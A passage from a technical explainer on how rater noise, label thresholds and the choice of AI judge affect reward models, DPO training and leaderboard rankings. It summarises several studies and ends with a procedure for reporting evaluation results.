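More than half of the gain over the plain mean came from the straight-line fit. A straight line corrects the overall scale but can't change which of two replies has the higher mean, so this part of the gain wouldn't help a developer who only needs pairwise comparisons.

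The researchers then distorted the judges' scores to imitate judges that had become stricter, more lenient or less likely to give extreme scores. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. The researchers attribute this stability to training, during which a learned combination estimates each judge's calibration. That explanation wouldn't apply to a judge whose strictness changes after training, for example because its developer updates the model.

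Distorting the ratings that the system was meant to predict did more harm. The researchers replaced some of the simulated raters with ones who always rated up to 2 points too high or too low, or who squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. When they replaced half of the raters, R² fell below 0.40. Random errors did less harm. A learned combination can therefore correct for differences between judges, but it still needs target ratings on a consistent scale. R² also penalizes errors of scale, so the system may have ranked the replies better than these figures suggest. Sprejer and colleagues didn't test the system on real people's ratings.

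The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions. The replies came from a general dataset, and probably few of them were harmful. A developer who reused these weights to train for safety could end up ignoring the most relevant judge.

### Random mistakes in comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model already expects raters to disagree sometimes. If the better of two replies has a reward 2.20 higher, raters prefer it 90% of the time. Now suppose that raters also click the wrong button in some comparisons, regardless of the replies. If *p* is the true rate of preference and *e* is the rate of wrong clicks, the observed rate is

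$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

With a true preference of 0.9 and 20% wrong clicks, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The reward model fits the gap that would produce the observed rate:

$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} = 1.05$$

The gap has shrunk from 2.20 to less than half. Other gaps shrink by different proportions:

| True preference | True reward gap | Observed preference | Fitted reward gap |
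|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

The better reply still gets the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong, but wrong clicks shrink the largest reward gaps most. With 20% wrong clicks, the observed preference can't exceed 0.80, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.39. The reward model therefore understates how much worse a dangerous reply is than a mildly flawed one, and collecting more comparisons of the same quality doesn't fix this.

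Wrong clicks also make the fitted reward gaps inconsistent with one another. Suppose raters truly prefer X to Y 90% of the time, and Y to Z 90% of the time. The fitted gap for each pair is 1.05, and together the two gaps imply that raters would choose X over Z in 89% of comparisons. With the wrong clicks, raters choose X in only 79%. No set of rewards matches all three rates, so the fitted rewards are a compromise.

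A developer can estimate *e* by including some pairs with an obvious answer, and then fit a model that allows for it:

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = e + \frac{1-2e}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

(Here *e* is the usual mathematical constant, not the error rate.) This assumes that wrong clicks are equally common for all pairs. In practice, raters make more mistakes on close pairs, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model already allows for those.

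### Mistakes that favor one side

Errors that always favor the same kind of reply are worse than random errors because they can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons, raters pick the longer reply without reading either one. If the two replies are equally good, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, and the model gives it a reward 0.41 higher. Random clicks would have left the rewards equal. If 55% of careful raters prefer the shorter reply, it wins only 44% of the recorded comparisons and gets the lower reward. The ranking is wrong whenever between 50% and 62.5% of careful raters prefer the shorter reply, and collecting more comparisons with the same bias makes the model more likely to learn that wrong ranking.

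Differences in raters' thresholds can cause either kind of error when a developer pairs labels from different raters. If the developer assigns each output to a random rater, a strict rater is equally likely to have labeled the better or the worse reply, and the errors roughly balance out. But if a strict panel labels one model's replies and a lenient panel labels another's, the errors mostly favor the second model. Random assignment avoids this bias and takes little extra work.

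### Turning "slightly better" into a number

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. If Δ is the reward of the preferred reply minus the reward of the other, and σ is the logistic function, the loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three ways in which developers have added preference strength:

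| Method | Loss | "Significantly better" | "Better" | "Slightly better" | "Negligibly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − *m*) | *m* = 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaled | −*w* log σ(Δ) | *w* = 3 | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Soft label | −*p* log σ(Δ) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−Δ) | *p* = 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

These methods treat the same word quite differently. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards in a pair apart once the gap between them has reached 2. The ordinary loss gives 0.12 for every label.

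| Method | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft label | −0.13 | 0.07 |

The margin loss favors a larger gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger, and the scaled loss gives strong preferences more weight. Only the soft label can push the rewards closer together. If "slightly better" is labeled with a *p* of 0.75, the target gap is 1.10, so training would shrink a gap of 2.

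Developers chose all of these numbers by hand. A rater who chooses "significantly better" for a pair of replies that others label "slightly better" triples the margin or the weight for that pair. Meta tried the margins in the table for its Llama 2 models but dropped the margin for Llama 3, because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing these numbers by applying the threshold model to reward gaps. Each label on a comparison covers a range of gaps, and training finds the boundaries between the ranges along with the rewards. This is called ordinal regression. The chance that a rater gives label *k* or a stronger one is

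$$P(\text{label } k \text{ or stronger}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - \zeta_k)}}$$

where ζ is the threshold for that label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 3 for "significantly better", with matching negative thresholds when the other reply wins. For a gap of 2, the model gives a 27% chance of "significantly better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better" and 11% of a tie. The remaining 8% goes to labels that favor the other reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the rater actually chose.

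The researchers trained reward models from three language models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging each method's results over these six settings gives the following accuracies on two benchmarks of reward models:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Scaled | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Soft label | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 0.785 | 0.638 |

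Learned thresholds performed best on average, but beat every other method in only 7 of the 12 combinations of setting and benchmark. The researchers' experiments with noisy labels suggest that some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

In those experiments, they deliberately corrupted a share of the training labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
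|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The model trained with every label moved did better than the one with 75% moved. Corrupting more labels shouldn't help, so differences of 3 or 4 percentage points can probably arise by chance. Most of the average gains from learned thresholds are no larger than that.

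The paper describes the one-level moves as "systematic shift noise" from annotators who consistently use the wrong thresholds, and concludes that the learned thresholds absorb such biases. But the appendix shows that each corrupted label was equally likely to move up or down, so the moves cancel out on average and there was no systematic bias to absorb. The moves also never reversed which reply was preferred, although "slightly better" could become a tie.

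The experiment most closely resembles a panel where half the raters use stronger words than they should, half use weaker ones, and each pair goes to a random rater. It doesn't cover a panel that is mostly strict, or one where strict raters handle certain topics. The method learns one set of thresholds for everyone, so it could adapt to a habit that all raters share, but not to individual raters. If a developer knows which rater labeled each pair, they could give each rater separate thresholds, as the rater models described earlier do.

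A second experiment tested whether thresholds could be added after training, much as Bisharat and colleagues adjusted a finished model. On 448 test pairs, the model with jointly learned thresholds predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. An ordinary reward model with thresholds added later reached at most 16% and 49%, respectively.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the later adjustment. The researchers fitted the added thresholds to the same pairs they had used to train the reward models, and models tend to be overconfident about pairs they were trained on. For the margin model, accuracy within one level fell from 78% on the training pairs to 49% on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to held-out pairs might have worked much better.

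### When raters want different replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that raters often disagree about which reply is better. Threshold models assume that raters agree on this and differ only in how strongly they say so. In two datasets where several people had compared or rated each pair of replies, raters favored opposite replies in 39% of pairs (MultiPref) and 24% of pairs (HelpSteer2), leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences.

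The researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements arise because raters apply different criteria. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, some raters preferred a 53-word answer and others a 356-word answer, and neither group made a mistake. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including how a model should refuse.

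A reward model trained on the majority label doesn't learn how much raters disagreed. One such model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings, gave the two replies in a pair rewards that differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed. The average difference was still 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label didn't solve the problem.

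Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of rewards for each reply. In one version, the model gives each reply an average reward and a variance, which is larger if raters are likely to disagree. On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred reply as often as a Bradley-Terry model did (66%), but it was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. It ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley-Terry model and 50% for guessing.

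That is a real improvement, but the detector is still weak. The cyberbullying models similarly failed to identify disputed comments. A developer could use the detector to choose which pairs to send to more raters, but using it to remove disputed pairs automatically would also remove many good ones.

After detecting a dispute, the developer still has to decide what the model should do. The developer can let users choose if raters disagree about length, but needs a rule if they disagree about whether to answer a dangerous question. Averaging the rewards would favor whichever side had more raters on the panel.

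### Allowing for noisier prompts

A newer approach lets pairs from some prompts influence training differently. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. The reward of a reply is implied by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. In their best method, the number that goes into the logistic function is

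$$\frac{\Delta - \tau k}{q}$$

where Δ is the gap in implied reward, *k* is the preference strength from 1 to 3, τ sets the size of the margin, and *q* is a scale for the prompt, between 0.5 and 2. A larger *q* makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap exceeds the margin. To estimate *q*, the researchers train five pilot models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and check how far the gaps on the remaining prompts are from the margins. The best method also divides the implied reward by the length of the reply.

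The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method. They used a separate reward model to judge whether each model's replies to 800 prompts were better than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Margins only | 54.8% |
| Margins and prompt scale | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction | 56.6% |
| Margins, prompt scale and length correction | 65.3% |

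Preference strength gave only a small gain by itself. With a smaller Llama model, margins alone won 50.6% of comparisons, which is no clear gain. The prompt scale and the length correction each added little alone, but together they added more than 10 percentage points. The researchers trained only one model per method, so a repeat could show a different pattern. In another test, which used GPT-4.1 as judge and corrected for length, the full method won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers, compared with 17.8% without the prompt scale and 16.4% for DPO.

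The prompt scale may reflect disagreement between raters, difficult tasks or errors by the pilot models. About 97% of the HelpSteer3 prompts have only one distinct pair of replies, which isn't enough to separate noise from a small difference in quality. With a margin of 1, for example, a gap of 2 and a scale of 1 give the same result as a gap of 3 and a scale of 2.

Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether preference strength predicts agreement. They set aside one rater's answer for a pair of replies and kept only cases in which the other raters agreed on the better reply. The rater they had set aside agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and in all of the nearly 4,000 cases where those preferences were medium or strong. Stronger words therefore do predict more agreement, though the perfect agreement may partly reflect filtering of the kind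 described earlier for HelpSteer2's preferences.

### Using a judge's score as the reward

When an AI judge's rubric score serves directly as the reward, the training method usually compares several replies to the same prompt. Lambert describes a version in which each reply's reward is compared with the average reward of the others. For *K* replies, the result for reply *k*, called its advantage, is

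$$A_k = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(R_k - \bar{R}\right)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average over all *K* replies. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A judge's uniform harshness therefore cancels out, as noted earlier.

Differences in thresholds don't cancel like this. Suppose a model writes four replies of severity 1, 2.5, 3 and 3.9, and the reward is minus the harm label:

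| Severity | A's label | Advantage with A | B's label | Advantage with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.9 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns to prefer the mildest reply when A is the judge, but it learns nothing from this group when B is the judge, because B starts using "somewhat harmful" only at severity 4. The model also learns no preference between two neighboring levels if the judge gives them the same number.

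Groups in which every reply gets the same label become more common as training succeeds. If 90% of a model's replies earn the top label, the chance that sixteen independent replies all earn it is about 19%. If 99% earn it, the chance is about 85%. A scale for training therefore needs thresholds that separate the replies the model currently produces, even if a scale for a safety report needs them elsewhere. If the judge's probability for each label is available, a score weighted by those probabilities can also separate replies that share a label.

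Many methods also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes some of the information in the labels. If three replies are "not harmful" and the fourth is "somewhat harmful", the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. It would get the same advantage if it were "extremely harmful". The numbers assigned to the levels affect the result only when a group contains at least three different labels. A developer who wants severe replies to count for more can subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

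Centering doesn't remove differences in judges' criteria either. If a judge rewards length, the longest reply in each group gets an advantage, however strict the judge is overall.

### Benchmark scores and trained models

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from benchmarks of fixed pairs of replies, which don't show how a language model trained with those rewards will behave. In *CDRRM*, for example, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a short rubric for each pair and another to apply it. Their largest version averaged 88.3% accuracy across three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for the best earlier rubric-based model with results on all three. They also found that many criteria in existing rubrics are redundant. Deleting a few at random and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

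These results come from choosing between two finished replies. The rubric writer reads both first, so it can focus on their differences. A model in training produces many new replies that need rewards, often in groups of sixteen, so the system would have to compare them in pairs or write rubrics differently. Training also steers the model toward replies that the judge overrates, and such replies may be rare in a benchmark.

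Trained language models provide more direct evidence, but it is limited so far. *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Judging the Judges*, described earlier, showed that the scoring method and the choice of judge affect the trained model. Khorasani and colleagues found little gain from preference strength alone.

The studies of vote shares, diverging preferences and learned thresholds measured predictions but did not train a language model on the resulting rewards. A developer choosing how to pool labels can train two models briefly, changing only the pooling, then ask people who didn't label the training data to compare the two models' replies.

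## Leaderboards, pass rates and the choice of a judge

Suppose two models both produce the four outputs from the earlier example. If rater A grades the first model and rater B grades the second, the first looks twice as harmful:

| | First model, graded by A | Second model, graded by B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm label | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "Very harmful" or worse | 50% | 25% |

The whole difference comes from the raters. If both raters grade both models, the models tie, as they should, but the pass rate still depends on who grades. A developer who releases a model only if at most 30% of its test outputs are "very harmful" or worse would reject the model based on A's labels and release it based on B's.

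Thresholds can also change which model ranks higher, even if each rater grades both. Suppose model X's outputs have severities of 1, 2, 7.5 and 8, and model Y's have severities of 3, 5.5, 6 and 6.5. A starts using "very harmful" at severity 5 and B at 7:

| "Very harmful" or worse | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 50% | 75% |
| B's labels | 50% | 0% |

A finds Y more harmful and B finds X more harmful, even though they would never rank any two individual outputs in opposite orders. Three of Y's outputs lie between the two thresholds, so they count against Y only when A grades. The comparison is fair if everyone grades every output, but someone still has to decide which threshold matters.

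### Twelve judges and a pass mark

AI judges can differ in strictness far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times, each time scoring five skills for a total of 0 to 1,000 points. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored. The researcher fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, although only the researcher's own records show the date.

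On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation wouldn't notice the 219-point spread.

On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient of the eleven judges were 15% to 33% of the score range apart, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of a group of eleven with a single pair exaggerates the contrast. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and the judges' standard deviation was still about 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

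Differences of this size can decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, these are the shares of all the Brazilian essays on which Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, disagreed with the human scores:

| Nova Lite's scores | Failed, but people passed it | Passed, but people failed it |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 56% | 1% |
| Corrected for average strictness | 10% | 16% |

The correction used 100 essays with human scores. It removed most of the wrongful fails but still left 26% of essays with the wrong pass or fail result. Some of those errors may be in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites.

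A single correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with good and bad work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect judges, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated, and a more accurate judge would score those higher.

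The researcher could test this better on the English essays by sorting them by one person's score and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges were relatively generous to weak essays in two of the four sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. A developer should therefore check a correction near the pass mark, where errors change the result.

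### An effect on rankings that the audit didn't find

The researcher also tested whether strictness distorts a ranking of the judges themselves, ordered by how well they agree with people (quadratically weighted kappa). The test had three steps:

1. Split the Brazilian essays at random into two halves, and use the first half to estimate each judge's strictness on each skill.
2. Remove that strictness from the judge's scores on the second half, and see which judges change places.
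3. Compare the largest change with what randomly shuffled corrections would produce.

Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped order. But the largest change in kappa was only 0.029, and it would have had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from chance.

Strictness could still affect rankings despite this null result. The judges' kappas on the full set of essays ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, and the test could have missed a change half as large as the gap between the best and worst judges. The audit also ranked judges rather than the systems they graded, so it provides little evidence about model leaderboards. If one judge grades every model equally strictly, its strictness doesn't affect their ranking, but the ranking can change if the judge is stricter with some kinds of reply than others. The audit didn't test for that.

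### New versions of the same judge

A leaderboard that stays online for a year may use several versions of its judge. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and all five changed in strictness:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
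| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If an evaluator graded last year's system with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, an equally good system would appear to have lost 133 points. This is the same mistake as giving one model to A and the other to B. The evaluator can avoid it by keeping the old outputs and having the new judge grade them too. The old judge may no longer be available, as happened when the provider cut off the researcher's access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

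If regrading everything costs too much, a small reference set helps. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays reduced the false drop of 133 points to nearly zero on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four largest changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

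A correction for judges' strictness may stop working when the rubric changes. When the researcher had eleven judges give one overall score instead of five skill scores, their strictness shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. In another test, rewording a Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of strictness (Kendall's tau 0.89), but rewording an English one changed the order considerably (0.56).

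### Running the same judge again

The simplest way to measure the effect of chance is to repeat an evaluation without changing anything. Yorke (2026) did this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* with Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares models' replies to difficult prompts with those of a baseline model. Yorke kept 500 prompts and two models' replies fixed. GPT-4.1 compared each pair in both orders and chose among five labels, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to score each prompt as a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini, the model under test.

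Yorke ran this setup three times on one day, with the judge's version fixed and output randomness at its minimum. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved against it, so the changes mostly canceled out in the overall score.

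Small changes in the total can still move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Ranked against published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

The 21.2% rate is probably high for Arena-Hard, because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close calls common, and each prompt's outcome depends on two verdicts. Reruns changed 43% of outcomes when another run had shown an exact tie, but only about 5% when it had shown a clear preference.

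*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found lower rates across ten models of varying strength. Four judges compared the models' replies with a baseline, and each judge repeated the work ten times. On an older version of Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons, but Gemini always put the same models in its top five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about as often (5.2%), but its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. How much a ranking changes therefore depends on both how close the models are and how often the judge changes its verdicts.

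Repeating the judgments also doesn't show whether a different set of prompts would have produced the same ranking. Ayyagari estimated this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new set of 500 prompts at random from the original 500, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt, pick one of the judge's ten runs at random, then rank the models.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each model stays ahead of the one below it.

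Ayyagari treated two neighboring models as indistinguishable if their order held in fewer than 95% of the repeats. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard were indistinguishable. The number was still six when Ayyagari removed the variation between the judge's runs. An evaluator who wants to separate such models therefore needs more prompts, because more runs of the judge won't be enough.

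### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge usually changes the results more than rerunning the same judge does. The table gives Ayyagari's results for the four judges. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Arena-Hard verdicts that change on a rerun | Agreement with Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking (tau) | Mean MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | | 9.58 |
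| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.87 | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 0.64 | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0.42 | 7.64 |

A tau of 0.64 means that Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, with a tau of 0.42, disagreed on about 13 pairs. With only ten models, two unrelated rankings could easily produce a tau of 0.42 by chance. The judges agreed better on AlpacaEval, another comparison benchmark, where tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. Part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from replies cut off by a length limit, which judges may penalize differently.

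The last column shows how a judge's strictness affects absolute scores. The judges rated the same replies, but their averages are almost 2 points apart. A score of 8.5 on MT-Bench would be above average with Sonnet 4.6 as judge and well below average with Gemini.

Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models in which one had a reason to be expected to win, such as being marketed by its developer as the stronger model. With Gemini as the judge, the expected model won all ten runs for 12 of the pairs. It won every run with every judge for only 8 pairs. In one case, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This may be because Gemini favors its own replies, or because it penalizes unfinished replies less than the other judges do.

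An overall score can stay almost the same even when a new judge changes many individual outcomes. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the overall score changed by only 0.18 points, but the outcome changed for 38.3% of prompts, about twice the rate for a rerun of GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score fell by 4 points and 35.0% of outcomes changed. The judges ran with different settings, which may explain part of the difference.

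Haiku 4.5 was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's tests, but it used only two different scores for the Thai exam answers.

### Changing the instructions

Like the reversal test described earlier, Yorke's measure of a change in wording subtracts the disagreement between identical runs. Yorke ran each version of the instructions at least twice and used the average of the two versions' rates:

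$$\text{excess} = D_{12} - \frac{D_{11} + D_{22}}{2}$$

Here $D_{12}$ is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between a run with the first version and a run with the second. $D_{11}$ is the share that differs between two runs with the first version, and $D_{22}$ is the share that differs between two runs with the second.

| Change to the instructions | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess |
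|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding help | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy before helpfulness | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Ask for a label without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Variation between runs explains most of the outcomes that differed after the first two changes. The effect of the coding description came mainly from mathematics prompts, for which the description was wrong.

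Asking the judge for a label without reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4% of prompts went from one winner to the other. The judge behaved as if it required a larger difference before naming a winner. It also became more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. Yorke had no human labels for comparison, so these results don't show which version was more accurate.

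The excess also rises when one version is more consistent than the other. Suppose a prompt is a win in half of the runs with the first version and a tie in the other half, but always a tie with the second. Then $D_{12}$ is 50%, $D_{11}$ is 50% and $D_{22}$ is 0, so the excess is 25 points, even though the second version's only outcome, a tie, is one that the first already gave in half of its runs.

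None of these tests isolates the effect of a graded word. Yorke changed whole packages of instructions, and the version without reasoning also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Ayyagari changed only the run and the judge. To find out whether "somewhat harmful" and "moderately harmful" produce different labels, a developer could write two rubrics that differ only in that word, run each several times with the same judge, and calculate the excess. If the excess is close to zero and the pass rate hasn't moved, the choice between the two words makes little difference for that judge and those outputs.

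### Choosing a judge when two labels fit

Evaluators usually choose a judge by collecting several human labels for each output, treating the most common label as correct, and picking the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select a poor judge when more than one label is reasonable.

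Imagine ten replies on the border between "somewhat" and "very" harmful:

| Rater | Labels that seem reasonable | Label given when only one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Somewhat, very | Somewhat |
| Judge J | Somewhat, very | Very |
| Judge K | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Judge K matches the people's labels on all ten replies and judge J on none, so the usual test selects K. But suppose the developer wants to block any reply that could reasonably count as "very harmful". J would block all ten, as the people would, and K would block none.

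Alternatively, people and judges can select every label that seems reasonable. The evaluator then calculates how often people select each label and how often the judge selects it over repeated runs, and adds up the squared differences. J's total is 0, while K's is 1 because everyone selected "very harmful" and K never did.

Asking raters to select all reasonable labels also separates two situations that look the same when they must choose one. If half of a panel chooses "somewhat" and half chooses "very", all the raters may think both labels fit, or they may really disagree, with each half accepting only the label it chose. If raters could select both, each label would get 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

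Guerdan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with multiple labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reported 34% in a test of five judges on toxic comments. Both figures are worst cases, and on some tasks the usual method picked the best judge.

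The size of the problem for human raters is still uncertain because the existing datasets contained only one label per person, so the researchers simulated which other labels people would have accepted. They did ask the judge models for both a single label and all the labels they would accept. On a task about summary fluency, the chance that a judge would also accept "fluent" after choosing "not fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on that task by one standard measure, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

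The easiest remedy is to tell raters what to do when two labels fit, or to add a clearly defined "maybe". Otherwise, evaluators can ask raters for every label they consider reasonable, which takes more effort. In the simulations, collecting both a single label and the full set of reasonable labels for only 100 outputs worked almost as well as collecting both for every output.

Panels of AI judges need this check too. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared the majority votes of panels of 5 to 17 judges with the reference labels of five benchmarks, and the panels were wrong on 19% to 37% of items. They also ranked the panels' decisions by risk, using signs such as how much the verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Keeping only the less risky half lowered the error rate from 23% to 6% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only from 34% to 20%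 on votes from Chatbot Arena. Some of the remaining errors on the Chatbot Arena votes may reflect differences in taste among voters.

### Reporting a result

The following procedure lets readers see how much of a result depends on the raters:

1. Publish the whole rubric, the judge's exact version and settings, the number assigned to each label, and the cutoff for a pass. Keep the outputs so that a later judge can grade them again.
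2. Have every rater grade every system. If that is too much work, assign outputs to raters at random and make sure that each rater sees a similar share of every system's outputs.
3. Compare the judge with people on a reference set of about 100 outputs, including many near the cutoff. Repeat this whenever the judge or the rubric changes.
4. Run the judge several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Report how many single verdicts change as well as how much the total moves, because training data and safety reviews use the single verdicts.
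5. Choose a few other reasonable wordings in advance, along with at least one judge from another developer. Run each combination at least twice and report all the results.
6. Report the pass rate at the neighboring cutoffs too, so that readers can see whether a different threshold would change the ranking.
7. Give an interval for each difference between systems that covers both the choice of prompts and the variation between runs. Ayyagari's bootstrap does this.
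8. Group the systems that the data can't separate.

These checks can be cheap with AI judges. The essay audit made about 110,000 calls to its judges for roughly $460.

The interval in step 7 should come from comparing the systems prompt by prompt. Suppose a judge labels 60 of system P's 500 replies "very harmful" and 75 of system Q's. On 35 prompts both replies get that label, on 25 only P's does, and on 40 only Q's does. The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

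$$\frac{\sqrt{25 + 40 - (40 - 25)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.016$$

The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so these data don't show that P is safer. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would give a wider interval, from −1.2 to 7.2. Neither interval includes the variation between runs of the judge, which could widen both.

Groups can overlap, because the data may show that P is safer than a third system, R, without separating Q from either. The evaluator can then publish each system's possible ranks, which are 1 to 2 for P, 1 to 3 for Q and 2 to 3 for R. Longer leaderboards also need a stricter standard than 95%. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally safe, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance.
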